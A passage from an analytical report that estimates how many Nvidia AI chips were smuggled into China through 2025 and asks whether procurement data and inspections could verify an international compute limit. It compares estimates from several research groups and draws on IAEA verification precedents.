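75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 = 143,000 chips

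Even before the last step, multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show that the news reports do little to narrow the estimate. Most of the spread comes from the volume per seller, which varies by a factor of 59, while the number of sellers varies by a factor of four.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because journalists had published less about their number. It also raised the maximum volume for April to July, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20 and Chinese buyers had more reason to look for smuggled chips. One dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of the $1 billion or more in smuggled chips that the Financial Times reported for that period. At about $42,000 a chip, that is about 9,500 chips in roughly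 a quarter, or 38,000 a year, close to Epoch AI's maximum of 40,000.

The resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

CNAS also tried counting the stock on offer. It found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single chips on three Chinese websites. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for single chips:

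57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Only some sellers mentioned their stock, some of the listings were probably fake, and two dealers may have been advertising the same servers, which both hoped to get from the same supplier. A count of stock in December 2024 also misses everything sold earlier. The data are good evidence that a market exists, but they can't reliably establish its size.

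### The same chips at both ends

Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so both methods estimate the same quantity, and adding their results would count chips twice. Five of the 12 cases on the diversion list also appear on Epoch AI's list of resale evidence. Some of the servers that dealers sold in the summer of 2025 may also have come from the alleged Super Micro scheme. The Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Super Micro's products, but it also mentioned servers from Dell and Asus, and nobody has established how much of the $1 billion came from each source.

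This overlap makes the two routes useful as a cross-check, since they are vulnerable to different errors. The diversion route goes wrong if prosecutors exaggerate or the assumed detection rate is wrong, while the resale route goes wrong if dealers exaggerate their sales or reporters count one dealer twice. A resale estimate of only 50,000 H100e would have been a good reason to doubt that most of the allegedly diverted servers reached China.

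The medians of 530,000 and 700,000 are fairly close, but this is only mildly reassuring because the ranges around them are so wide that they would overlap even if one median were several times too high.

Epoch AI combined the two routes by repeatedly drawing one random result from each and averaging the pair, with more weight on the diversion route. The combined median, 660,000, is still nearer the resale figure because both routes occasionally produce very large totals, and a result of 3 million raises an average much more than a result of 200,000 lowers it. Averaging also narrows the range, because an extreme result from one route is usually paired with an ordinary one from the other. The combined interval therefore starts at 290,000, while those for the separate routes start at 180,000 and 230,000. The narrower range is justified only if the two routes' errors are largely unrelated. They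 share some evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Serial numbers would provide a much better check. Suppose investigators recorded the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips on sale in China and found that 250 came from servers in known diversion cases. That would suggest that the known cases cover about a quarter of the market. The estimate would be biased if the known smugglers' servers were easier to find than others, but it would be based on data about chip smuggling rather than a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion.

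### How independent the three estimates are

CNAS's median estimate for the number of chips diverted in 2024 was about 140,000, with a range from around 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, covers the whole period through 2025 and gives a median of 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

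| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | about 140,000 | CNAS's figure | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | none | 312,000 | 480,000 |

ChinaTalk took CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each chip as one H100e, and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025, for a total of 452,000. But CNAS had assumed that about a third of the 2024 chips were older A100s, so they amount to about 103,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. Using that figure would have lowered ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes more chips and a larger share of B200s and B300s.

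The three estimates share sources and methods, so their similarity is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024, and its simulation for 2025 is similar to CNAS's. Epoch AI's resale route uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and for their ordinary volume. All three draw on many of the same newspaper investigations, and Epoch AI thanks both CNAS authors and ChinaTalk's analyst for their feedback. Only Epoch AI's diversion route is largely independent of the other estimates. The Malaysia trade gap that Juniewicz found comes from different data, but some or all of the servers in that gap may have been legal.

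Earlier estimates also changed substantially as new cases appeared. In October 2023, a CNAS paper gave a 50 per cent chance that smugglers would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. CNAS's later median estimate for that year was 11 times as high. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro indictment alone.

CNAS also seems to have given too little weight to large buyers. Its estimate for diversion by working cloud companies assumed one to ten companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. But it gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024. Super Micro's customer and Megaspeed, both very large buyers, now make up about 90 per cent of Epoch AI's list. Large buyers may have become more important in 2025, or investigators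 may find them more easily.

### A drop in the bucket or a third of China's chips

In October 2026 Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. CNAS concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine US controls significantly. Both can be right about the numbers, because an amount that is small compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales can still be large for China, which was CNAS's concern.

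Epoch AI's median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. It also reports that the 300,000 H100e or so in its list equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which would therefore be about 1.2 million. The shares for the ends of its interval follow from these figures:

| Smuggled through 2025, H100e | Share of the world's stock | Share of the stock in China |
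|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | about 1 per cent | about 19 per cent |
| 660,000 | about 3 per cent | about 35 per cent |
| 1.6 million | about 7 per cent | about 57 per cent |

Smuggled chips are therefore a small share of the world's stock across the whole range of estimates, but at least a substantial share of China's. Even 3 per cent of the world's stock is about as much computing power as the American AI company xAI had at the end of 2025. But xAI could run its chips in large clusters with Nvidia's support, whereas the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

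CNAS's own estimates of the smuggled share for China were lower, at about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training models and 6 per cent of the power for running them. The estimates covered only 2024, before the large B200 shipments, and China's total included up to 1.1 million Huawei processors containing dies from TSMC. CNAS also assumed that the legal H20 was much more efficient than the H100 at running models, relative to its rated speed, so smuggled H100s counted for less in the second figure.

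Grunewald, one of the two CNAS authors, wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. His figure cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's estimate of one third, because much of the remote access was legal when he wrote.

The day after publishing its study, Epoch AI (2026) added the smuggling estimate to its data on who owns the world's AI chips. Figures for China's holdings taken from those data therefore also depend on the guess about detection.

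### New cases and the outlook for 2026

None of the three estimates goes beyond December 2025, but cases that have surfaced since April 2026 offer a rough test of the detection rate. *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China* (Popa, 2026) reports that the servers Greg Lui allegedly smuggled went through Malaysia and Singapore. Those servers would hold roughly 7,000 to 12,000 chips. Any that arrived by the end of 2025 were among the undetected chips Epoch AI tried to allow for.

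A much larger case followed in November. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* described shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which later accounts put at about 240,000 chips. Grunewald writes that Chinese companies moved these chips into China. However, EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) says that Chinese customers received some of the chips but only rented others in foreign data centres, and that the number physically in China has not been established. Some of these chips may also be Megaspeed chips already on Epoch AI's list.

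Even so, the report makes a detection rate of 80 per cent harder to believe. At that rate, the simple calculation leaves only about 56,000 H100e undiscovered in April 2026. The 240,000 chips included H100s and H200s, which count as one H100e each. If most were these models, and just a quarter of them had entered China by the end of 2025 without being on the list, that quarter would exceed 56,000 H100e. A detection rate of 25 per cent leaves about 677,000 H100e undiscovered, which could include all of the network's chips.

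Analysts should raise the total after such a discovery only if it is larger than the hidden smuggling already assumed. The simple estimate of 902,000 included a large allowance for schemes that nobody had found. If the network was one of those, the total should stay much the same and the detection rate should rise, to about 46 per cent if all 240,000 chips were new and counted as one H100e each. On the same assumptions, adding the case to the list and dividing by 25 per cent again would overstate the total, at about 1.67 million.

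It is unclear whether smuggling is rising or falling in 2026. Epoch AI thought that looser export rules and the exposure of several large schemes might reduce it. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the looser rules by November, so buyers still had a strong reason to get chips by other means. The November restrictions on renting chips abroad may increase demand for smuggled hardware, while the new licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours should make it harder to obtain.

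Tom's Hardware reported in October that the Israeli security firm Lava had identified 32 B300s, which are newer than the chips in Epoch AI's main cases, within China Telecom's network. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were.

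## Whether procurement intelligence can set a ceiling on a rival state's compute

Smuggled chips are only one part of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. To check a compute limit, an analyst would need the whole amount:

compute available = legal imports + smuggled chips + home production + capacity rented abroad − retired chips

ChinaTalk did most of this calculation in 2026 and estimated 2.8 million H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. To show that China was keeping to a limit, though, an analyst would need an upper bound on its compute.

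### China's compute, term by term

The table gives ChinaTalk's figures and a rough update to the end of 2026, explained below.

| Term | Through 2025, H100e (range) | End of 2026, H100e | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | 500,000 | A100s sold before the 2022 controls; weaker cards sold in 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (194,000–1.35 million) | 660,000, with nothing added for 2026 | Schemes that nobody has found |
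| Home production | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | 1.91 million | Unit counts, and how well the chips perform |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | 1.03 million | Cloud companies do not disclose their Chinese customers' share |
| Retired chips | not subtracted | not subtracted | Nobody publishes figures |
| Total | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 4.1 million | |

ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. This is too wide for a 90 per cent range, because the total would reach either end only if all four estimates missed badly in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the 90 per cent range is roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But that assumes the four separate ranges are right, and the one for rented capacity depends heavily on guesswork.

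Legal imports are the most precisely known term because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue, but the total still depends on the unit used. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because their rated arithmetic performance is low. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. If each H20 counted as one H100, legal imports would be 1.7 million H100e instead of 460,000.

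Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that China made itself, and nine smaller designers for the rest.

Retired chips make little difference to the total so far. If China had already scrapped every A100 and A800 it legally bought, the total would be about 100,000 H100e lower. A verifier would still need proof of disposal, because a state could report 100,000 H100e of old chips as broken and keep running them elsewhere.

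Two other figures roughly agree with ChinaTalk's. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI companies need and also got about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk describes that method as less precise and more dependent on guessing, so the match may be luck. A reader of the first article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese government official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. If the official meant 16-bit petaflops, the total is about 1.6 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. An official count probably leaves out many smuggled chips, which might explain the difference.

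### From 2.8 million to more than 4 million

Domestic production has changed most since 2025. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Figures from the market research firm IDC, cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), imply that Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon together shipped about 390,000 chips in the first half of the year. ChinaTalk rates their chips at about a sixth of an H100 on average, so at that pace the three companies would add the equivalent of roughly 130,000 H100s over the full year.

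The update also replaces ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's 660,000 and adds the 40,000 or so H200s that Grunewald thinks have legally entered mainland China. In millions of H100e:

0.50 + 0.66 + 1.91 + 1.03 = 4.10

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a slightly higher figure of 4.6 million H100e for October 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Smuggling in 2026 could explain the difference. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, points to at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026, at $350,000 to $450,000 a server. At $400,000 for a server with eight B300s, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100e. Some of those sales may have been legal, as in the Malaysia gap.

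Nanos and colleagues also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, that is 1.5 million H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025. That amount would bring China's total to nearly 5 million.

The estimate of legal imports for 2026 may also be too low. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of the year, before the first reported H200 deliveries. Most were presumably weaker cards that needed no licence. If all 678,000 averaged a quarter of an H100's computing power, they would add about 170,000 H100e.

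Estimates of Huawei's output differ even more. The Hudson Institute quotes an earlier Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for 2026. At about 2.3 H100e each, that is 140,000 to 365,000 H100e, well under half of Epoch AI's figure.

### Counting from the factories

New smuggling cases can only raise the lower bound on a rival state's compute, and a year without any could mean that smuggling has stopped or that smugglers have become more careful. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as lower-bound estimates, because they cover only verified systems.

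A ceiling requires a count from the other end:

most that China can own = chips made worldwide − chips accounted for elsewhere

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate a ceiling on China's compute. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to named companies outside China and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

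The figures given in "chips" must be in H100 equivalents (H100e). They come from Epoch AI's ownership data, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's roughly 5 million H100e at about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. The figure of 1.12 million for China confirms the unit. ChinaTalk lists about 3.2 million physical chips that China either bought legally from Nvidia and AMD or got from Huawei, nearly three times that figure, but those chips come to 1.16 million H100e.

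Confusing H100-equivalents (H100e) with chip counts matters to anyone looking for missing hardware, since a million H100e could be about 440,000 B200s or more than 3 million A100s. The two are also easy to confuse. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* credits China with 4.6 million accelerators, and the Institute for Progress gives the same number in H100e for a different quantity.

Subtracting 15.7 million from 20.2 million leaves a ceiling of 4.5 million H100e on what China could have owned at the end of 2025. China could have owned that much only if every owner Epoch AI had not named were Chinese, which is certainly false. Epoch AI says the unnamed owners include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and national laboratories. The largest of these cloud companies, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active data centres. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, subtracting its chips would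 lower the ceiling to about 3.7 million. Other non-Chinese owners could lower it further by showing how many chips they own.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use this remainder as a rough bound on the largest possible hidden cluster, but it is a guess because nobody has done the tracing yet.

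### How firm the balance is

The figure of 15.7 million traced H100e is an estimate, and nobody has counted the chips in the owners' buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales, then divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. If Microsoft bought fewer chips than estimated, the difference belongs to someone else, possibly in China. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has found the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million H100e.

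Subtraction also turns a small error in the world total into a larger one in the ceiling. If the world total were 5 per cent too low, there would be another million H100e to account for, and the ceiling of 4.5 million would have to rise by more than a fifth. The balance also leaves out China's smaller chip designers, who had made about 200,000 H100e by the end of 2025, as well as chips that Nvidia and others had made but not yet sold.

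Customs records provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a study that used them to estimate that, since 2022, about 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. The ownership data give China a similar share, about 9 per cent, once smuggled chips are included. SemiAnalysis compares shipments with installations directly and says it has consistently found more chips leaving the factories than it can place in data centres outside China. This is the right comparison for setting a ceiling, but much of the data behind it is private.

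The balance is also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the world stock at the end of 2025. If the unnamed owners kept their share of about 17 per cent, they would hold more than 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, up from 3.4 million. A ceiling rising this fast will soon stop being useful unless tracing improves as quickly.

### Memory, chipmaking machines and Huawei

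Because Nvidia's sales records cannot show how many chips China makes, analysts can instead look for a component that China cannot easily replace. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, and Chinese firms were only beginning to produce it in quantity in 2026.

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect around the end of 2024. Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight such stacks, so the stockpile was enough for at most 1.6 million 910Cs, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, before any production losses. Huawei also obtained more than two million dies from TSMC through Sophgo, enough for about a million 910Cs at two dies each. Analysts could have used records of these purchases to set a ceiling on how many 910Cs Huawei could make from foreign parts.

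The same method would have failed for 2026. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's expected output shows why:

| Memory used | Expected Huawei chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Slower memory of another type | 750,000 |

Huawei designed a version of its new Ascend 950 that probably uses slower memory than HBM, which Chinese factories can produce in large quantities. An analyst who assumed that every AI chip needs HBM would have missed half of Huawei's output. The slower memory makes this version less useful for some work, but the chip has the same processor as the HBM version and the same H100e value.

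Smuggled memory is hard to measure too. Epoch AI looked for unusual rises in the published revenue of two Samsung distributors, treated the excess as sales of smuggled HBM and converted it into gigabytes at an assumed price. It calls the result highly speculative.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. This could set a ceiling on home production, but a very loose one. SemiAnalysis conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. A wafer has room for roughly 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950, and each chip needs two. If half the dies work, SMIC could make:

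720,000 × 140 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = about 25 million chips

That is nearly 13 million H100e, about 14 times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce. SMIC also makes chips for phones and other products, and there is not enough memory for 25 million AI chips. A ceiling based on SMIC's machines is therefore a poor guide to actual output.

The share of dies that work is also uncertain. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of less than 50 per cent at SMIC, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. If SMIC improved from 50 to 75 per cent, it could produce half as many working dies again with the same machines.

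Equipment records are more useful for spotting changes than for setting a ceiling. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and Epoch AI expects this to limit SMIC's technology until at least 2030. But many tools for stacking chips are not export-controlled, and their sales are partly public. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such tools, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. Analysts could take an increase like that as a sign that new factories are coming, but they could not use it to work out how many AI chips those factories will make.

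### Chips that never cross China's border

The world balance assigns chips to owners, and some owners in the United States are Chinese. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. Its chips could easily be counted in the American part of the balance, and they may not stay in the country. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned American companies had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips reaching China.

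Rented capacity is a bigger problem for a ceiling. When a Chinese company rents servers in Johor from an American cloud company, the chips belong to the American company and are treated as accounted for in the balance. The balance can therefore set a ceiling on the compute China owns, but not on the compute it uses.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the compute left over after American AI companies have rented theirs, and estimates that China could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. According to the analysis, the low end is more likely if press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's figure of about 1 million is close to that end. But a ceiling has to use the upper bound, which is twice the 4.5 million H100e that China could have owned.

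A ceiling on China's computing power would have to count rented chips in full. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of communication delays. This is unconvincing if the chips are all in one data centre, since they mostly exchange data with one another during training and the distance to China hardly matters. A reader of its article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese rules on sending data abroad are the greater obstacle.

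The rented total may now grow more slowly. The Institute for Progress expected it to reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, but made that forecast before the United States extended its licence rules to such rentals in November 2026. Nvidia had already begun restricting them. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's overseas partners. If cloud companies have to report their Chinese customers to meet these rules, rented capacity could change from the least certain term in the estimate to one of the better documented.

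### A hidden cluster of 100,000

Verifying a compute limit may require detecting something much smaller than these errors. CSIS argues that what matters is how much compute a state can concentrate in one place, and estimates that leading American training runs use about 100,000 processors. ChinaTalk's range is 3 million H100e wide, 30 times the size of a 100,000 H100e cluster, so its estimate of the total can't show whether such a cluster exists.

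The world balance works no better. A cluster of 100,000 H100e is 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million H100e produced by the end of 2025, so analysts could rule it out by subtraction only if their combined error in production and holdings were below 0.5 per cent. Including Nvidia's expected output for 2026 lowers that limit to about 0.2 per cent. No published estimate is close to that accurate.

A building with 100,000 H100e would be conspicuous, however. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's AI campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, holds about 81,000 H100e and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied the site mainly from satellite images, which show that whole villages were demolished to make room for it. Smuggled B200s would need less space and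 electricity. About 44,000 would equal 100,000 H100e and draw roughly 85 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a cluster of that size difficult to hide but cannot rule out that a state could hide one with serious effort.

A ceiling could still help verify a more generous limit. If China had agreed to own no more than 10 million H100e at the end of 2025, a ceiling of 4.5 million would have shown that it was complying, even with a large allowance for chips missing from the balance. The same ceiling could not have shown whether China was complying with a limit of 2 million, because its actual holdings could have been above or below that limit.

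### Whether a tighter ceiling is possible

The best argument for a tighter ceiling is that few companies can make these chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM on a large scale. Inspectors with access to their records could replace estimates of production with counts. They could also compare the number of finished chips with the memory and wafers used to make them, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* proposes for checking sales estimates. A factory that reported 100,000 chips but had received memory for 130,000 would have to explain the difference.

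Five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, so inspectors could check most of it by dealing with those five. If they had a register of serial numbers, they also wouldn't have to subtract one large estimate from another.

Old chips would also matter less with time. Annual sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and inspectors tracked every new chip, those made before tracking began would be only about a sixth of the world's stock after two years. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if no new chips escape, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. However, the hidden chips would remain, and a cluster of 100,000 H100e could still train a model.

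The first objection is that setting a ceiling would require access to China, because TSMC and Nvidia cannot count Huawei's chips, the fastest-growing part of the total. Inspectors would have to visit SMIC and the memory makers, check how many wafers they process and see where the finished chips go. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that such controls work and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, which are far more numerous and may become useful for training.

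Cloud companies would have to disclose which customers use their chips and who owns those customers. A Chinese developer could still rent through a foreign front company, much as the buyer in the Chengdu example ordered its servers. Chips with the expected serial numbers would all be in the right building in Johor, and the ceiling on China's own holdings would be correct but would omit the chips the developer was using.

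With cooperation from TSMC, the memory makers and the large cloud companies, a ceiling on the foreign chips China owns looks achievable, perhaps to within several hundred thousand H100 equivalents. A ceiling on all the compute China can use would also require Chinese consent to factory inspections and reliable information about cloud customers. Even then, ruling out a single hidden cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents would probably require searching for the cluster itself.

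## Using a diversion lead to judge compliance with a compute limit

Purchase records cannot rule out a hidden cluster, but they can lead inspectors to particular machines. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to limit their compute, and investigators then caught the front company in Kuala Lumpur buying servers for the developer in Chengdu. To prove a violation of American law, investigators would have to show that someone lied about the end user. A false end-user form would be poor evidence, however, that China had broken the agreement.

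### What would count as a breach

The buyer in a smuggling case is usually a company, but an agreement binds governments, so how far a government answers for the company depends on what it promised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory that is more powerful than 16 H100s, whoever owned it, and enter it in a register with serial numbers. A single server with eight B200s exceeds that threshold. If a Chinese company kept one off the register, China would be in breach even if no official knew.

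Whether officials knew still matters for how other states should respond. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring governments to report violations by their own companies, because they can normally detect them sooner than foreign inspectors can. A government that failed to report one might then be complicit. That test is a little harsh, since governments miss many violations. American agents did not stop Hao Global's first order, for 480 H100s, although the buyer and the supplier were both in the United States.

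A lawful purchase can also lead to a breach of the agreement, for example if a Chinese-owned company buys chips in the United States and they end up in an unregistered cluster in China. Smuggling chips into China would break American law, but it would not breach the agreement if China had entered them in the register.

Finding an undeclared chip proves possession but not use. Proof of possession may be enough to judge compliance with a cap on holdings. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors checking such a cap need not look at use, provided they can establish that no large undeclared clusters exist. Proof of possession is not enough for a limit on training, though Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by making the failure to declare chips a breach in itself.

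### How the IAEA uses intelligence from states

The IAEA has dealt with similar evidence for decades. It has no spies, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They would leave spying on AI programmes to those agencies too, because an international body that could spy would be a new risk to every state.

The IAEA checks one state's claims about another against the accused state's declaration, measurements by the agency's inspectors, satellite images and trade data. In North Korea in 1992, inspectors' samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency's board called for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would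 leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs were persuasive because the agency had already found a discrepancy itself. Because North Korea refused the inspection, the agency could report it to the UN Security Council without having seen inside either site.

The agency has also received false procurement evidence. In February 2003 the United States gave it letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's staff compared the letterheads, names and signatures with genuine documents, and found that one letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before its date. In March the agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. Its staff could establish this quickly because they had the letters themselves rather than only an American summary, which would have given them no signatures to check.

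States often refuse to let the IAEA share their information with the country it concerns. In 2008 the agency reported that it was not authorised to give Iran copies of much of the information about Iran's suspected weapons work. Iran called the documents forgeries, and the agency could not easily press it for a detailed answer to papers it could not study. By November 2011 the agency had received information from more than ten states, including procurement and financial records, and judged it credible overall. Information from several states may still come from a single source, such as one defector.

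The IAEA's other main protection is that its staff establish facts and question the accused state, while a board of member states decides whether that state has broken its obligations. Neither this separation nor document analysis helps much against a selective informant. A government can mislead the agency with accurate leads if all of them concern its rivals. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to check each other. That seems reasonable for violations by those two, but it would help less with violations by their allies.

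### From lead to finding

For AI chips, a verification body could work through these steps:

1. Record the lead, who supplied it and what the body may do with it.
2. Rate the source and the claim separately.
3. Compare the serial numbers with the declarations of every country involved.
4. Ask those countries for an explanation.
5. Request access to a site, to records or to people.
6. Reach a finding that goes no further than the evidence.

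In a hypothetical case, an agreement allows the United States and China 10 million H100e each and otherwise follows the draft's rules. China has declared 6 million. Malaysia has also joined. The United States reports that a reseller in Kuala Lumpur bought 5,000 servers with eight H100s each, and that nobody has registered them. The servers contain 40,000 chips, worth about $1 billion at $25,000 per chip. The United States has the manufacturer's sales list and an intercepted message in which the reseller tells a company in Hangzhou that the servers are on their way.

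The Americans would hesitate to hand over the reseller's message. The draft treaty requires its technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China, so Beijing would learn that the Americans were reading the reseller's messages. Scher and colleagues say the body must convince intelligence services that their methods are safe with it, but do not explain how it could under this rule. The Americans would probably share the serial numbers and keep the message for their own assessment, which the draft allows.

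The body's staff can confirm the sales list with the manufacturer, so they can give it a high rating. If American officials only describe the message, the staff should treat the claim about Hangzhou as an allegation by an interested party. The staff then search every country's register for the serial numbers and find none, which leaves several possible explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What it would mean |
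|---|---|---|
| A register is out of date | The servers are in Malaysia and arrived since its last update, at most 90 days ago | Malaysia adds them |
| The reseller sold them one or two at a time | Invoices, and buyers who can show the machines | Probably no breach, because two such servers are not above the 16-chip line |
| A Chinese company has them without officials' knowledge | Company records and a prompt answer from Beijing | China failed to declare a private cluster |
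| A Chinese government project has them | Official orders or payments | China concealed them deliberately |

None of these would put China over its ceiling, since another 40,000 H100e would bring its total to only 6.04 million. The question is whether China's declaration was complete.

Under the draft, a country must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based the procedure, allows ten days. Five days leaves very little time to trace a private buyer through several middlemen, and the servers could easily be moved in that time. By the draft's figures, 40,000 H100s could break its ban on large training runs in about seven hours. The body might therefore question Malaysia about the reseller first and approach China once it has a site to watch.

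Malaysia could allow an end-use check at the reseller's warehouse straight away, but a visit in China would be harder to arrange. The draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site that the host must open within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. The draft's consensus rule seems to cover findings as well, so China could also block a finding against itself.

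The lead also has a more basic weakness, which is that it points to a company rather than the specific building needed for a challenge inspection. With at most 20 such inspections a year in each country, inspectors could not visit every data centre around Hangzhou. Asking for the company's purchase records and interviewing its technicians would be a better start.

Suppose China agrees, and inspectors find 3,200 of the servers in the company's data centre, where they are used for video recommendations. The company bought through a reseller out of habit, because for years it could not buy such chips openly. The inspectors cannot find the other 1,800 servers. The body can conclude that China failed to declare 25,600 chips, but it has no evidence of forbidden training. Another 14,400 chips are missing, and the body cannot conclude that they are in China.

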